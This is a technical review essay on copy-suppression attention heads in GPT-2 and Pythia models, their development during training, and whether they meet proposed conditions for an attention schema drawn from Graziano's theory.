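Head 10.7 doesn't suppress most function words, but all three of McDougall and colleagues' theories predict this exception, so it doesn't show which is right either. There is little naive copying of these words to correct, their short unembedding vectors may make the model less confident in them, and tied embeddings raise their logits less.

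A head's function in a finished model may also differ from the reason it formed. Head 10.7 suppresses related forms of a word, such as "prison" after "prisons". McDougall and colleagues point out that it could have learned this long after it started suppressing exact copies. Researchers need to study the model during training to find out why a head formed.

### Copying comes before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the training of three Pythia models. At first the models choose between the two names more or less at random. Then for a while they prefer the repeated name, so "John gave a drink to" is more likely to continue with "John" than with "Mary". They learn to prefer the right name only later.

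In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy reached a low of 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine other runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. The average low in those runs was 27.7%.

At the low point, a set of attention heads copies the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin chose these heads using one group of sentences and tested them on another. When they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name occurs twice, the logit difference rose by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. To check that the heads were copying a name and not just reacting to repetition, they replaced the values the heads read at the first "John" with those for another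 name, and the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name.

The researchers then looked for which head in the fully trained model most suppresses the repeated name. At the low point in training, the same head barely attended to the second "John". Finally, they put the head's fully trained weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
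|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Attention to second "John" at the low point | 0.0088 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference with the trained head's weights | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Share of the gap to the final model closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
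| Accuracy with the trained head's weights | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

Because the transplanted head had to work with the early model's own activations, much of the information it needed must have been in the residual stream before the original head learned to use it. In the 160M model, the head learned quickly to attend to the second "John", with its attention reaching 0.849 only 1,000 steps after the low point. Its direct effect on that name's logit took longer to develop, going from −0.03 to −1.34 over the same 1,000 steps and to −6.22 by the end of training.

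The suppressing head explains only part of the recovery. The transplant left 32% to 65% of the gap unclosed, so other components must also have improved. In the finished models, replacing the head's output with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, but accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%.

Information about the repetition also changes from harmful to essential during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the middle layers' residual stream at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length. In Pythia-160M, this raised the logit difference by 0.92 at the low point but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. The information is harmful early on because the model learns to copy the repeated name before it learns to rule it out.

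This order fits the theory that suppression corrects naive copying. It fits the overconfidence theory less well, at least the version in which the model has pushed a probability so high that little is left to gain. At the low point, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the right name. But these probabilities come from name-task sentences, and the heads learned from ordinary text, where the words they suppressed may have been much more likely. Pythia has no dropout or tied embeddings, so neither can explain why its suppressing heads form.

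The heads in this study lower the wrong name's logit, as GPT-2 Medium's head 19.1 does. GPT-2 Small's negative name movers lower the right name's logit, so the study doesn't directly show how heads like 10.7 develop. It is also unclear whether the Pythia heads follow the copy-suppression rule. Head 8.9 might attend to "John" because earlier components have promoted that name, or because they have marked it as repeated.

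The same order may be common in other models. Dahiya and Blondin found that by step 1,500 in two of Stanford's GPT-2 training runs, information about repeated names was already making the model's answers worse, while the heads that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing those heads' outputs lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one run and 1.51 in the other. In OLMo-1B, an open model from another family, information at the second "John" also changed from harmful to helpful, but the researchers didn't trace the suppressing heads, so this evidence is less specific.

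They don't show why copying develops first. Suppression may only become useful once there is copying to correct, or the model may learn the two skills in that order because of its training data. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by delaying copying during training and checking whether suppression is delayed too. The published checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so they show only roughly when each head changes.

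### A suppressing head that can't see what it suppresses

Much simpler models can learn suppression too. The model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) has one layer, no MLPs and usually two attention heads. It receives a list of ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and has to output them in increasing order. To choose the next number, a head attends from the current number to the next larger number in the list, and its OV circuit copies that number.

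When the researchers used random lists, the two heads divided the numbers between them, each copying some ranges. They then trained the model on lists in which the average gap between neighbouring numbers was 2.2 instead of 4.7. The heads again divided the numbers at first, but one head's share gradually shrank until that head switched to suppressing every number it attended to, while the other copied them all. The two heads had similar attention patterns, as a name mover and a negative name mover do in GPT-2 Small.

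Because the heads are in the same layer, the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. It must use the input directly to find the number to suppress, so its negative weights alone don't show that it responds to a prediction. Head 10.7, by contrast, runs after the name movers, and its attention changes with their output.

The suppressing head also has the opposite effect on confidence, making the model slightly more confident. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the head's output with an average, accuracy stayed the same, but loss and entropy rose slightly. A suppressing head can raise confidence if it suppresses the competing numbers more than the right one. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that such heads lower the copying head's confidence where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and raise it where copying is nearly always right.

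Whether suppression appears depends on how much the gaps between numbers vary. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those with little variation produced one working head and one that was almost switched off. More variation led to suppression, and with still more, the two heads split the numbers between them.

The researchers think this happens because training also penalises large weights. If one head can do the task almost alone, the penalty shrinks the other head's weights. A head with small weights can't take over a range of numbers, but it can make a small correction across all of them. Suppression could therefore let a spare head be useful with only small weights. This explanation may not apply to GPT-2 Small, where many heads and MLPs contribute to each prediction.

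Further training turned a model whose heads divided the numbers into one with suppression, but training a model with suppression further on the original random lists didn't make its heads divide the numbers again. So a suppressing head may persist even when the data that produced it are no longer typical of the model's input.

### Fine-tuning strengthens the negative heads

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found that fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on name-task sentences strengthened both its name movers and its negative name movers. We might expect training on only this task to weaken the negative name movers, since the name they suppress is always right. The average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 6.3 after one pass through the data, 11.6 after three and 26.8 after 100. Backup head 10.10 began to act as a name mover, and its direct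 contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

This growth may be a by-product of stronger name movers. Their output makes a negative head attend to "Mary", so a larger output could produce more suppression even if the negative head's own weights stayed the same. Once the model gives the right name a probability close to 1, training does little to weaken the heads that suppress that name. Reducing overconfidence and correcting naive copying can't easily explain the growth, because copying the right name never fails on these sentences.

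Chhabra and colleagues connect the stronger negative heads to self-repair. Removing the name movers from the fine-tuned model should lift more suppression than before fine-tuning, so self-repair should increase in absolute terms. But their main experiments measured how strongly the heads act and how much removing them changes the answer, not self-repair itself. Removing groups of the original heads changed the logit difference much more after fine-tuning than before. The remaining heads may therefore recover more logits than they used to without recovering a larger share of what was lost.

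The researchers also fine-tuned the model to give the wrong answer, using sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the logit difference fell to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers switched to suppressing it. A copy-suppression head could make this switch with little change to its weights, because it suppresses whichever name the earlier heads promote.

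## What would count as a predictive model of attention?

A component can respond to attention, or even control it, without containing any description of it. To judge whether copy suppression amounts to a model of other heads' attention, we need to know what such a model would have to do. The idea of a model of attention comes from attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues first proposed in 2011. The theory tries to explain how the brain controls its attention and why people say they are aware of things.

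### Attention schema theory

In the brain, attention is a competition between signals. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe how a bright or sudden stimulus can win automatically, while a person's goals can strengthen some signals and weaken others. The winning signals have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. They argue that the brain controls this competition better if it has a simplified model of it, which they call the attention schema. The model would describe the current state of attention, how attention tends to change and what follows from attending to something. It would leave out neurons and synapses, because the brain doesn't need those details to direct attention.

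Attention schema theory is modelled on the body schema, the brain's running estimate of where the parts of the body are. Errors in this estimate affect movement. If something pushes your hand closer to a cup and the body schema doesn't register the change, you reach too far and may knock the cup over. Similarly, if a stimulus draws your attention and the attention schema doesn't register this, you should find it hard to move your attention away.

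Some experiments fit this prediction, if we assume that people are unaware of a stimulus when the schema fails to register their attention to it. In a 1997 experiment by McCormick, a target usually appeared on the opposite side of a screen from a cue. People shifted their attention to the other side when they noticed the cue, but their attention stayed near the cue when they didn't. In a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues, people picked out digits from a stream of letters while dots moved in the background. The dots distracted people most when only 5% of them moved together, too few for people to tell the direction.

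Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, consider the dot experiment the better evidence. In McCormick's experiment, people may have controlled their attention better simply because they had more information about cues they had noticed. But Thorat and Chopra point out that even in the dot experiment, a stronger signal could cause both awareness and better control. Neither experiment therefore shows that control depends on a model of attention.

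The theory's account of awareness is more disputed. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, argues that a person looking at an apple has one model of the apple and another of their attention to it. The model of attention leaves out the physical mechanism, so the person describes a vivid, non-physical experience of the apple. *From cacophony to hierarchy* is one of several works that call such a theory illusionist, meaning that consciousness isn't what it seems to be, though Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion". Thorat and Chopra, like the philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer, object that an incomplete description of attention doesn't explain why experience seems so hard to reduce to a mechanism. This objection doesn't affect the claim about control, because a network could have a model of its attention even if that model doesn't explain awareness.

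### Why control is not enough

Graziano and Webb contrast two ways of learning to grasp an object. One is to try out muscle forces and repeat those that succeed. The other is to learn a model of how muscle forces move the arm, and use that model to choose the forces. Either method can produce a well-controlled arm, so we can't infer from good control alone that there is a model. Similarly, GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, but this alone doesn't show that the S-inhibition heads contain a description of the name movers' attention.

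Research on movement offers a stricter idea of a model. Signals from the arm take time to reach the brain, so a controller that relied on them alone would always be correcting an out-of-date position. A forward model avoids this by using a copy of the motor command to predict the result:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x̂ₜ, uₜ)

Here x̂ₜ is the estimated current position, uₜ is the command and x̂ₜ₊₁ is the predicted next position. Suppose your hand is 10 cm from your body and the command should move it 3 cm further. The forward model predicts 13 cm while the senses still indicate 10 cm. If feedback later shows that the hand is at 12 cm, the brain can use the 1 cm error to correct both the movement and the model.

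In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) distinguish this kind of prediction from a description of the body's current position. They think the body schema includes both and that an attention schema should too.

Graziano also appeals to a theorem from control theory. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Suppose the system is in state s, the regulator responds with r, and together they produce an outcome z = ψ(s, r). A good regulator, in their sense, makes the outcomes as predictable as possible by minimising their entropy:

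H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so r = h(s) for some function h. This is because a regulator whose response to state s sometimes leads to a common outcome and sometimes to a rarer one could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the first response.

In this theorem, being a model means only that the function h exists. The standard objection is that a thermostat regulates a room with almost no model. If it turns the heating on below 20°C and off above, each temperature has one response, so h exists. But the thermostat contains no information about the weather, the walls or how warm the room will be in ten minutes. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to have a separate description of the system that could be wrong or used for anything else.

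A thermostat with a forward model, by contrast, might turn the heating off at 19°C because it predicts that the hot radiators will warm the room by another degree. If someone then opens a window, the prediction will be wrong and the room will stay too cold.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't need predictions because it measures the temperature directly and small errors don't matter much. A predictive model is more useful when a controller can't easily observe what it controls, or when feedback arrives too late. Whether attention meets either condition depends on the system, and researchers have tested this by building artificial networks with an attention schema.

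### Networks that play catch

Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The ball moves down a 10-by-10 grid in which every other pixel is black or grey at random, which makes the ball hard to find. The network can move a 3-by-3 window that removes the noise inside it, and this window serves as its attention. A second grid, the attention schema, shows the network where the window is.

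This schema doesn't predict anything. Wilterson and Graziano supplied it as an exact copy of the window's position and trained the network only on the game's score. The network gained half a point for each step with the ball in the window and lost half a point otherwise. It also gained two points for catching the ball or lost two for missing it.

After 150,000 games, the network with the schema earned about 3.5 out of 5 points for keeping the ball in the window. A network trained without the schema earned about 0.4. The second network could in principle have found its window, the one clear patch in a noisy grid, so the schema mainly made existing information easier to use. Wilterson and Graziano suggest that the network with the schema also learned to predict how its attention would change and stored this knowledge in its weights, but they didn't test this directly.

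In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn a schema for itself. They replaced the exact copy with a square that started at the window's position, but which the network moved separately from the window. The game's rewards were again the only training signal, so the network got no direct reward for making the square follow the window.

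The trained network relied on the square. Its tracking score fell from 3.74 out of 4 to 0.93 when Piefke and colleagues made the square move at random. They also trained a second network to work out the window's position from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random and 1.6% by chance. The randomly moving square still gave some information about the window's position because the two started together and both moved down one row at each step.

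The square was an inexact copy of the window, but a network with an exact copy did no better, with a tracking score of 3.73. The square helped most when half the pixels were noise. It hardly mattered when every pixel outside the window was black, because the window was then easy to see. This fits the comparison with a thermostat, which needs no model because it measures the temperature directly.

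However, the trained network almost always kept the ball in its window, so a square that tracked the ball would also reveal roughly where the window was. The experiment doesn't show whether the square represented the ball or the window.

### Networks trained to predict their own attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, trained a schema to make explicit predictions. Their agents used transformer-style attention in cooperative games, such as keeping away from moving ghosts. In each agent, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, predicted the vector that attention would finally output. Training reduced the squared error

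(ĥ − h)²

where h is the actual output and ĥ is the prediction. The agents also learned from the game's rewards. The same recurrent network produced a mask of ones and zeros that left some attention scores unchanged and switched off others.

Liu and colleagues compared this design with four others, including one with no schema and one whose schema received attention's output but didn't control attention. The full schema had marginal advantages in preliminary results. Masking the attention scores also worked better than masking attention's output or the agent's choice of action, which suggests that it matters what the schema controls.

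But their schema predicts a weighted sum of values rather than the attention weights themselves. That sum depends on both where the agent attended and what it found there, so a recurrent network could predict it fairly well from the content of the scene, with little information about the weights.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this design for image classification. They acknowledge that transformer attention works very differently from the brain's, but argue that both select which information will have more influence on later processing. Their network predicts its own final attention, after the mask has changed it. In training, this prediction had a weight of 0.05 and image classification had a weight of 0.95.

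The schema didn't significantly improve classification, but it helped on a task that involved another network's attention. Farrell and colleagues took attention patterns from a "sender" network, scrambled half of them, and trained a "receiver" network to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones.

| Network with a schema | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 80.87% |
| Sender only | 70.61% |
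| Receiver only | 54.58% |
| Neither | 52.78% |

Most of the benefit came from the sender's schema, which made the sender's attention easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict itself also learns to be more predictable. The mask may also have helped, because it sets some attention scores to zero, which may make scrambling easier to detect. In either case, a network can get better at predicting its attention by simplifying that attention instead of improving its model of attention.

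Pairs of networks also had to colour in a picture together without choosing the same pixels. Their average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema and 1.76 when neither did. Again, the schema seemed to help mainly by making a network easier for its partner to predict.

In both studies, the recurrent network uses its state to produce the prediction and the mask separately. The prediction can be accurate without passing through the mask, and the mask doesn't take the prediction as input. The network may therefore use different information to predict attention than to control it.

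Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put a schema inside the attention calculation of a transformer. Before the softmax, their module compresses the matching scores between queries and keys into entries from a learned codebook. It then reconstructs the scores from these entries, and the layer adds the reconstruction to the original scores. The training loss is

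L = L_task + λ(L_recon + L_VQ)

where L_task is the error on the main task, L_recon is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, L_VQ keeps the compressed scores close to the codebook entries, and λ sets the weight of the last two terms.

Saxena and colleagues report that the module makes image classification more accurate, speeds up learning and helps with noisy or unfamiliar images. The reconstruction, which they describe as a prediction, targets the scores that the layer has just computed, not future attention. Some of the module's effect might not require a model, because a perfect reconstruction would double every score and so sharpen attention. For two positions whose scores differ by 1, the weights would go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12.

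### Five testable conditions

Attention schema theory also appears in work on assessing AI systems for consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) sets out a method for judging how likely a system is to be conscious, using indicators derived from scientific theories. A 2023 report by several of the same researchers gives attention schema theory a single indicator, "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention".

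The indicator requires a state that represents attention, makes predictions and helps with control. The work on body schemas adds that a model can be wrong, and other accounts of the theory suggest that it should work in more than one situation. This gives five conditions for deciding whether some internal state of a network is a predictive model of attention:

1. The state covaries with routing, and not only with the content that routing delivers.
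2. It runs ahead of the routing or its effects.
3. It can be wrong about the routing.
4. The network uses it to control attention.
5. It holds across contexts.

Graziano's account of how to tell what a model represents supports the first condition. If you close your eyes and describe the position of your arm, your description usually changes when your arm moves, so we can infer that it comes from a model of the arm. To apply this test to a network, a researcher has to separate routing from content. In the catch game, they could move the window away from the ball and check whether the state follows the window or the ball. In a transformer, they could shift attention between two positions with identical values, which changes the routing but not the output. It is less clear how closely the state must follow the routing, since Piefke and colleagues found that an imprecise schema worked as well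 as an exact copy.

The second condition is the most contested. Forward models and the word "predictive" in the indicator both support it, but the indicator also refers to the "current state" of attention. Graziano and Webb stress that internal models describe the present as well as guide action, and the schema that Wilterson and Graziano supplied was purely descriptive. A state that only records where attention is now could therefore count as an attention schema in a weak sense. To count as a predictive model, it should contain information about attention that the network has not yet computed, such as the pattern of a head in a later layer, or about the effects that attention will have.

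The third condition is less disputed. People who have lost an arm can still feel a phantom limb, which Graziano takes as evidence that the brain's model of the arm is separate from the arm. A head's attention weights, by contrast, can't be wrong about where that head attends. To test whether a state is a model, researchers can give it a false value while leaving the routing unchanged, then check whether the network makes the mistake expected from that value. This is a better test than looking for random errors, which any noisy signal has. Wilterson and Graziano turned their schema off but never gave it a false position.

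Using the state for control is central to the theory, and both catch experiments support this condition by showing that performance falls without a working schema. But Graziano and Webb suggest that a model of attention could also help to predict one's own behaviour or someone else's, and Farrell and colleagues found benefits only in tasks of this kind. To show control, a researcher has to change the part of the state that represents attention and find that attention changes as a result. Removing a whole module is weaker evidence, because the module may do other things.

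The fifth condition has the least direct support. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) interpret the theory as an account of how attention adapts to new contexts. Graziano and Webb make the related point that the body schema can guide many different movements because it describes the body instead of prescribing one action. They expect an attention schema to cover thoughts and emotions as well as sights. None of these researchers says that a model must work everywhere, and a forward model of one room's heating would still be a model. The condition is useful mainly for excluding a rule that happens to match attention on a single task.

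None of the five designs clearly meets every condition:

| Design | Covaries with routing | Runs ahead | Can be wrong | Controls attention | Holds across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch game, exact copy | Yes, by design | No | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Catch game, movable square | Unclear, may follow the ball | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Cooperative games | Unclear, predicts output | Only within a step | Yes | Probably | Partly |
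| Image classification | Probably | Only within a step | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| ASAC transformer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

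## Do suppressing heads model other heads' routing?

Nobody seems to have argued in print that copy-suppression heads do or don't model other heads' attention. Researchers studied heads 10.7 and 11.10 to explain suppression and self-repair, so we have to infer an answer from their experiments.

The closest published claims concern whole models. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, presented at a 2026 symposium, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues argue that the largest language models have begun to monitor and adjust their own attention. They acknowledge that their evidence relies on models reporting honestly about themselves. They propose a stricter test: find an internal variable that seems to model attention, change it, and check whether the model's priorities and reports both shift as expected. They don't discuss suppressing heads. GPT-2 Small can't usefully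 describe its own processing, so only the priorities part of the test could apply to it.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares another behaviour to the deliberate control of attention. The researchers steered models towards an irrelevant topic, such as cooking, while asking about something else, such as how to organise a closet. Some models started off topic and then returned to the question. A control experiment suggests that they were mostly responding to the text already written. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself only 2–3% of the time, and about half of those corrections succeeded. A model can therefore recover from a distraction by reading its own output, without monitoring its attention. Head 10.7 might do something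 similar within a single prediction.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also report a surprising degree of coordination across attention heads. But heads can coordinate by responding to the same signals, without representing what other heads are doing.

Head 10.7 might model the attention of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The best candidate for such a model is 10.7's query at the final "to" of the name task, which determines where the head attends. The head computes this query from everything that earlier layers have written at that position.

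Head 10.7 behaves as a component would if it tracked the name movers' attention and compensated for it. It attends to the same name as the name movers, prefers that name because of what they wrote, and lowers the name's score before the model makes its final prediction.

### Content or routing?

A state that models routing should vary with where the name movers attend, not only with the name they output. Similar attention patterns are weak evidence of such a state, because two heads can attend to the same place when they read similar inputs. In Urdshals and Urdshals' list-sorting model, the copying and suppressing heads had similar attention patterns even though neither could read the other's output.

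Suppressing heads don't always have the same attention patterns as copying heads. In a few runs, such as those with lists of only three numbers, one head copied and the other suppressed, but the two attended differently. GPT-2 Medium's head 19.1 suppresses the wrong name, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that it does so without interfering with the heads that promote the right one.

The suppressing heads' dependence on the name movers' output is better evidence that they model routing. When McDougall and colleagues replaced that output in the input to heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two heads lost nearly all of their preference for "Mary". But a name mover's output depends both on where it attends and on the information there, so this result is also consistent with the suppressing heads not modeling routing.

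An earlier head's routing affects a later head only through the earlier head's output. Farrell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a spotlight move around a picture and judged whether it followed a real person's gaze or visited the same places in random order. People did better than chance, which suggests that they have an implicit model of how attention normally moves. An equivalent test of 10.7 is impossible, because scrambling a name mover's attention weights while keeping its output the same wouldn't change 10.7's input. We can only ask whether 10.7 uses information about where a name mover attended, in addition to which name it wrote.

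A sentence that mentions "Mary" twice makes this question precise. Suppose a name mover puts a share α of its attention on the first "Mary" and the rest on the second. Its output is

o = αv₁ + (1 − α)v₂ = v₂ + α(v₁ − v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors it would write if it attended entirely to one occurrence. Information about α reaches later heads only through the difference v₁ − v₂. If both vectors promote "Mary" equally, the unembedding direction of "Mary" cancels out of this difference.

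Head 10.7 can follow the name mover only if its query responds to v₁ − v₂ in a way that separates the two occurrences. If we hold layer norm's divisor fixed, moving all of the name mover's attention from the second "Mary" to the first changes the gap between 10.7's scores for them by

T = (v₁ − v₂) W_Q W_Kᵀ (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ / √d_h

where the weights belong to 10.7, and x₁ and x₂ are the streams it reads at the two occurrences. If T is zero, 10.7 ignores which "Mary" the name mover read. If T is 2, moving the name mover's attention makes 10.7 favour the first "Mary" over the second about 7.4 times more strongly than before, because e² ≈ 7.4. Researchers could calculate T from existing weights and a single run, but nobody seems to have published it.

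Other results suggest that suppressing heads respond to the content they receive rather than to where earlier heads attend. An unembedding direction identifies a word but not its position, and this direction alone is enough to make head 10.7 attend to the matching word. Removing 10.7 provides a further test, because it changes the content that reaches head 11.10 but not where earlier heads attend. McDougall and colleagues conclude that 11.10 often suppresses a word more when 10.7 is removed. If its suppression depended on the earlier heads' routing, it should stay about the same, but it seems to depend on how much of the prediction is left to suppress.

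The unexplained part of the name movers' signal, which lies outside the unembedding direction, is the most likely remaining source of support for the routing view. It distinguishes "Mary" from "John" and could do so by indicating a position, but it could equally represent the name in another form. The evidence so far shows that both heads respond to content, but not whether 10.7 also uses information about where that content came from.

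### Reaction or anticipation?

A predictive model should contain information about attention before it occurs, or about effects that are still to come. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already attended and written their output by the time head 10.7 computes its query, and head 11.10 runs even later.

The strongest case for anticipation is that head 10.7 lowers the score of the model's favoured word before the final prediction is settled. The last MLPs and layer 11's attention heads have yet to contribute, so that word could still change. A forward model similarly uses a present estimate to make a correction before the final result is available. But 10.7 can make its correction without estimating the final result, by responding to earlier components' promotion of the word, which is already in the residual stream.

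We can separate these possibilities because the name task contains something close to a command, the S-inhibition heads' signal, which steers the name movers before they attend. Wang and colleagues found that the name and position information in this signal accounts for all of the average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names. A head that read this signal could in principle predict where the name movers would attend.

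Head 10.7 has access to the same signal. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output in the negative heads' input, they left the S-inhibition heads' output in place. If 10.7 had predicted the name movers' attention from the steering signal, or repeated their calculation, it should still have preferred "Mary". But both negative heads lost almost all of that preference, so we can infer that they respond mainly to the name movers' output. The slight preference that remained in 10.7 could come from a small amount of anticipation or from other components that favour "Mary".

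Ahmad and colleagues describe this kind of compensation as the passive release of a connection that already exists. Their evidence that 10.7 responds with a fixed negative gain supports this, but a fixed gain doesn't rule out a model. The simplest forward models also have fixed weights:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Ax̂ₜ + Buₜ

Here A and B are constant matrices, and the prediction changes because the estimated state x̂ₜ and the command uₜ change. The important difference between this forward model and head 10.7 is the signal their weights act on. The forward model's weights turn a command into an estimate of a result that doesn't exist yet, whereas 10.7's weights act mainly on a result that earlier heads have already produced.

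Present evidence suggests that heads 10.7 and 11.10 react to other heads' attention. They act before the final prediction only because other components come after them in the model.

### Can the heads be wrong about routing?

To make a model of attention inaccurate, an experimenter has to change what the model indicates without changing the attention itself. McDougall and colleagues came close when they added extra copies of head 9.9's output to the input of a negative head's query. Head 9.9's attention stayed the same, but the negative head's attention score for "Mary" rose, as we would expect if 9.9 had copied the name more strongly.

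On the routing view, the query now misrepresented 9.9's attention. A simpler description is that it misrepresented how strongly the model was predicting "Mary". Adding only the part of 9.9's output along the unembedding direction of "Mary" also raised the score, and that part contains no information about where 9.9 attended. Both descriptions predict the rise, so the experiment can't show that the query was wrong about routing.

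Head 10.7 can suppress a correct word, or one that later layers would have rejected anyway. On the name task, the word it suppresses is always correct, although McDougall and colleagues note that the suppression isn't strong enough to change the model's top prediction. Nobody has shown that the head suppresses wrong copies more than right ones when the two are equally likely, as we would expect if it modelled copying mistakes.

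The condition is therefore met for a model of the next word but remains untested for a model of attention. Testing it properly would require a signal that indicates only where a name mover attended, and nobody has found one in head 10.7's query.

### Steering and predicting

As Saxena and colleagues summarize attention schema theory, the schema predicts and describes attention, and is separate from the process that directs it. The theory also requires the schema to help control attention. In the name task, some heads direct attention and others respond to its results, but no head clearly uses a prediction of attention to control it.

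The S-inhibition heads meet the requirement for control much better than 10.7 does, because changing their signal changes which name the name movers attend to. Their signal also comes before the attention it affects, and experimenters can make it point to the wrong name. But a command can have all of these properties without being a prediction. The instruction "turn left" comes before a turn and can send a driver the wrong way, yet it isn't an estimate of which way the driver will go. To show that the S-inhibition signal includes a prediction, researchers would have to find a part of it that estimates the name movers' response and that the model uses to adjust the command.

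Head 10.7 can't adjust the name movers' attention, because they have finished by the time it runs. It can't directly influence them at later words either, because its output at each position reaches only layer 11 and the final processing steps, while the name movers in layer 9 read an earlier version of the residual stream. It can affect them only by changing the text the model generates. If 10.7's suppression makes the model output "war" instead of "love", all the heads will receive "war" as part of the next input.

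Head 10.7 affects head 11.10, probably by making it attend less to the suppressed name. This doesn't require any information about 11.10, because lowering a prediction removes some of what 11.10 responds to.

The query also determines where 10.7 itself attends, but this isn't control through a model. The query is part of the calculation that produces the attention weights, so it can't also be a separate prediction of them that could prove false. On the evidence so far, neither negative head meets the condition for control.

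### What stays the same across contexts?

Head 10.7 does best on this condition. It suppresses names on the name task, repeated tokens in random sequences, and many kinds of words in ordinary text. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' post about copy suppression, treats the head as an example of a component that matters on a particular task without having knowledge specific to that task.

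Head 10.7 lowers the score of a promoted word both on the name task, where name movers promote it, and in repeated sequences, where induction heads do. These heads find the word in different ways, so the shared result is good evidence that 10.7 follows a rule about promoted words, but it counts against 10.7 modeling routing. In ordinary text, an MLP can also promote a word that appeared earlier. MLPs have no attention pattern, so if 10.7 responds to their promotions in the same way, there is no routing for it to model in those cases.

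A head that modeled routing in general would also have to handle signals that vary between settings. Franco and colleagues traced the name task in four languages and found that models reused the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. A head that inferred routing from these signals might need to read them differently in each language, whereas one that responds to promoted words can use the fixed unembedding directions.

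The evidence that head 11.10's behavior generalizes is weaker. It also suppresses names, but researchers have tested it much less on ordinary text, and its response to the name movers depends heavily on 10.7. We can conclude that 10.7 follows a rule about content across contexts, but no one has shown that it represents other heads' routing in any context.

### Suppression that reads nothing

The suppressing head in the list-sorting model seems more predictive than head 10.7 in one respect. It runs at the same time as the copying head, so it can't read that head's output before correcting for it. Training must have fitted its weights to what the copying head usually does.

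But this head is less of a model, because its activations don't depend on what the copying head does in the current run. If an experimenter switched off the copying head or made it copy a different number, the suppressing head would still write the same vector. Urdshals and Urdshals similarly think it is harder to describe their head as correcting another head's error, because it has no access to the other head's output.

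The list-sorting head corrects for an error that earlier heads usually make, and it would keep applying the same correction if those heads changed. Head 10.7 instead responds to what the earlier heads have written on the current input. Neither head needs information about the routing that produced that output.

Head 10.7 may partly react to other heads' output and partly predict it. It reads what 9.6 and 9.9 wrote, but it can't respond to the output of name mover 10.0, which promotes the same name from the same layer. Training could still have made 10.7's suppression strong enough to offset what 10.0 usually adds, though nobody has tested this.

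In the list-sorting model, the suppressing head's attention changes along with the copying head's as the list changes, because both heads read the same list. A researcher who only recorded attention patterns could mistake this correlation for one head tracking the other. To test for tracking, an experiment has to change one head's attention or output while the text stays the same.

### Experiments that would separate the two views

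Four experiments could show whether 10.7 responds only to a promoted word or also to where an earlier head attended.

| Experiment | If 10.7 follows content | If 10.7 follows routing | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the name movers' attention on "Mary" but make them write "John" | It attends more to "John" | It continues to favour "Mary" | Only a less specific version |
| Promote "Mary" without any head attending to her name | It attends to "Mary" as usual | It attends to "Mary" less | Partial |
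| Mention "Mary" twice and move the name movers' attention between the two | Its preference between them stays the same | Its preference moves with theirs | None for 10.7 |
| Decode the name movers' attention from 10.7's query, with the name held constant | Decoding is no better than chance | Decoding works, and removing the decoded signal changes 10.7's attention | None |

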